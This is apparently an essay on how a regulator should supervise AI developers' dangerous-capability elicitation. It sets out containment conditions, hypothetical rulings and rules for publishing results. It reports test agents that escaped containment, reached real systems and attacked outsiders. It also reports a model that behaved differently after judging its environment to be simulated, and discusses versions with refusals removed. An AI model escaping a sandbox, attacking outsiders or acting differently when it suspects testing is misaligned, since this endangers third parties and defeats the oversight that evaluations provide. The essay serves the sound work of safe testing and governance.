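The comparison with virology fails mainly because cancelling an experiment prevents a dangerous virus from being created, while cancelling elicitation leaves the developer with the same model, which it usually still plans to offer to millions of people. Not knowing what the model can do protects nobody, whereas finding a dangerous capability would let the developer strengthen the safeguards before launch.

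Most elicitation also creates nothing lasting. Extra computing time and better prompts reveal what an existing model can do, and the heightened ability disappears when the test ends. Further training is closer to gain-of-function work because it produces a more dangerous model that somebody could steal. Agents are harder to contain than viruses in one respect, because an agent with a difficult task may search for ways out of containment, which a virus does not do.

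The balance of risks depends heavily on containment. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that elicitation will show that a model needs stronger safeguards, and that those safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack by 0.6 percentage points. Elicitation then prevents an expected $60 million in damage a year. If contained testing adds 0.01 points to the yearly chance of such an attack, it adds $5 million in expected damage and is clearly worthwhile. If careless testing adds 0.2 points, it adds $100 million, which is more than it prevents. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a supervisor should allow the work but require containment.

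### Containment conditions

Most of the conditions a supervisor would need correspond to something that went wrong in 2026, and they draw on the precautions Anthropic and AISI adopted afterwards.

| What went wrong | Condition |
|---|---|
| AISI gave agents open internet access | No internet by default, and a written reason and technical limits for any exception |
| A partner's faulty setup connected Claude to the internet | Testers check the isolation before each evaluation, and first ask the model to find weaknesses under close supervision |
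| OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown software flaw | More than one barrier, so that a single flaw does not lead outside |
| Some agents believed that no permitted solution existed | Testers confirm that the task is solvable |
| Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone | The prompt states the permitted targets and actions |
| AISI noticed the attacks only after they had begun | A live monitor that can end a run and alert a person |

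Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. If the model is told it has no access and then finds that it does, it may conclude that the internet it has found is simulated.

Two further conditions cover model access and the storage of results. Only a few named people should have access to a version of the model with its refusals removed, and the developer should record every use and delete the version when nobody needs it. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts and on-site review rooms for outside evaluators. Under the European code, developers should give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, but protect it properly. The developer should also store hazardous results separately from ordinary research records.

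Containment can make test results less reliable, because an agent may behave differently if it detects that its environment is artificial. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI found its behaviour hard to interpret. A supervisor should therefore allow limited internet access if the developer can show that a sealed test would miss something important and that a monitor can reliably stop the agent in time.

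No law imposes these conditions as a set. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop good practice, not to mandate requirements. A network of ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on testing in July. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported this two days before the agents' first attacks. Australia's government also has guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. An examiner can use such documents as evidence of what careful testers do, but should accept other methods that work equally well.

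### Ruling on elicitation with containment

The developers in these four cases are fictional. The first trains a version of its new model that doesn't refuse requests, and makes it as good at hacking as a well-funded criminal gang could make it. The developer meets all the conditions above, finds that the model can break into well-defended networks, and delays the launch to strengthen its safeguards.

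The supervisor should make no finding, even though the developer has created something that could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands. The developer did what a prudent company would do and acted on the result. Criticism from an examiner would discourage other developers from looking for dangerous capabilities.

If staff left the dangerous version on an ordinary company server after the tests, the supervisor should issue a matter requiring attention, because someone could steal the version and use it to attack those same networks. The danger would come from poor storage, so the developer should have to secure or delete the version but should not have to stop testing.

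### Ruling on elicitation without containment

A second developer runs thousands of hacking tests on a model about as capable as Mythos 5. The safeguards are off, the model has open internet access, and there is no live monitoring. The developer's staff plan to read a sample of the records afterwards.

The supervisor should issue a matter requiring attention. By August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all disclosed incidents in which test agents reached real systems, so the developer can't say the danger was unknown. A successful attack on widely used software could spread to hospitals or power companies, and basic network controls cost little by comparison. The finding should require the developer to stop these tests until the controls are in place, but allow any safely isolated tests to continue.

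Timing would affect the ruling. A developer that ran the same tests in early June could have pointed to common practice. The examiner might still have relied on Judge Hand's reasoning about cheap precautions, but an observation would have been more likely, and a fine would have been unfair. The ruling would also be milder for a model too weak to do serious damage.

The developer would remain responsible if it hired an outside evaluator, because it decides who receives a version without safeguards. It should write the containment conditions into the agreement and check that the evaluator meets them. A supervisor would be justified in finding an unsafe practice if the developer's agents had already attacked outsiders and managers, knowing that the monitor would remove most of the risk, switched it off because it kept interrupting the tests.

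### Ruling on omission

A third developer tests its new model with a small computing budget and one attempt per task, leaving the model's ordinary refusals in place. The model fails most of the hacking tests, and the developer releases it to the public with light safeguards. The previous model had come close to the danger threshold in the developer's framework, and the new model's scores were still rising when the tests stopped.

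A supervisor would likely issue a matter requiring attention. Nearly all the experts surveyed in 2023 agreed that developers should evaluate dangerous capabilities, and an evaluation does not measure those capabilities if the model can score low just by refusing. The leading developers report making a greater effort to draw out capabilities, and the extra computing would have cost far less than a delayed launch. Harm is reasonably foreseeable because the previous model was already near the threshold and the developer based its safeguards on a misleading score.

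The supervisor should require new tests that match what a plausible criminal could do. Until those tests are complete, the developer should apply the safeguards that its framework prescribes for models above the threshold. The developer can choose its own methods, and the supervisor should not insist on the newest technique.

The supervisor would make an observation rather than a finding if the developer had assumed its model was dangerous, applied its strictest safeguards from the start and tested that they worked. Weak elicitation would then have exposed the public to little extra danger. This defence would fail for an open-weight release, because users can remove the safeguards. The supervisor would also make no finding if thorough testing had shown the previous model to be far below the threshold and quick comparisons showed no material improvement in the new one.

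The most serious finding would be appropriate if a developer's engineers had already shown that the model scored well past the threshold with a larger budget, but its managers reported only the lower score and kept the light safeguards. The lower score would be accurate, but the managers would know that it understated the danger.

### Ruling on publication of the results

A fourth developer has done the work safely and wants to publish it. Outsiders need to know how hard the developer tried to draw out the capabilities, because they can't interpret a score without knowing the computing budget and methods behind it. AISI recommends reporting how the score changes as the budget grows. But publishing the prompts, training data and transcripts could help a criminal repeat the work.

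The supervisor should make no finding if the developer publishes the scores, the budget, the categories of method and its conclusions, and withholds the material that would let somebody reproduce a dangerous result. California's law already allows such redactions if the developer explains them. The developer should let a qualified outsider check the full record, since it could otherwise use secrecy to hide poor work. AISI and Anthropic handled the July transcripts this way. A few researchers at each organisation saw the complete versions, a larger group saw redacted ones, and AISI arranged an independent review by METR.

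If the developer planned to publish everything, including transcripts that gave an amateur a workable route to a biological weapon, the supervisor should issue a matter requiring attention before publication and, if necessary, seek a temporary order. Once published, the transcripts would be as hard to recall as a model's weights. The examiner would have to show that the material added something dangerous to what is already public, since much of biology is in textbooks. Vague unease would not justify suppressing research.

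Hacking results should be handled differently, because the danger may be temporary. If the tests uncovered flaws in real software, the developer should tell the people who maintain it and give them time to fix the flaws before publishing the details. Once most users have installed the fix, publication can help defenders more than criminals, and the supervisor would have no reason to object.
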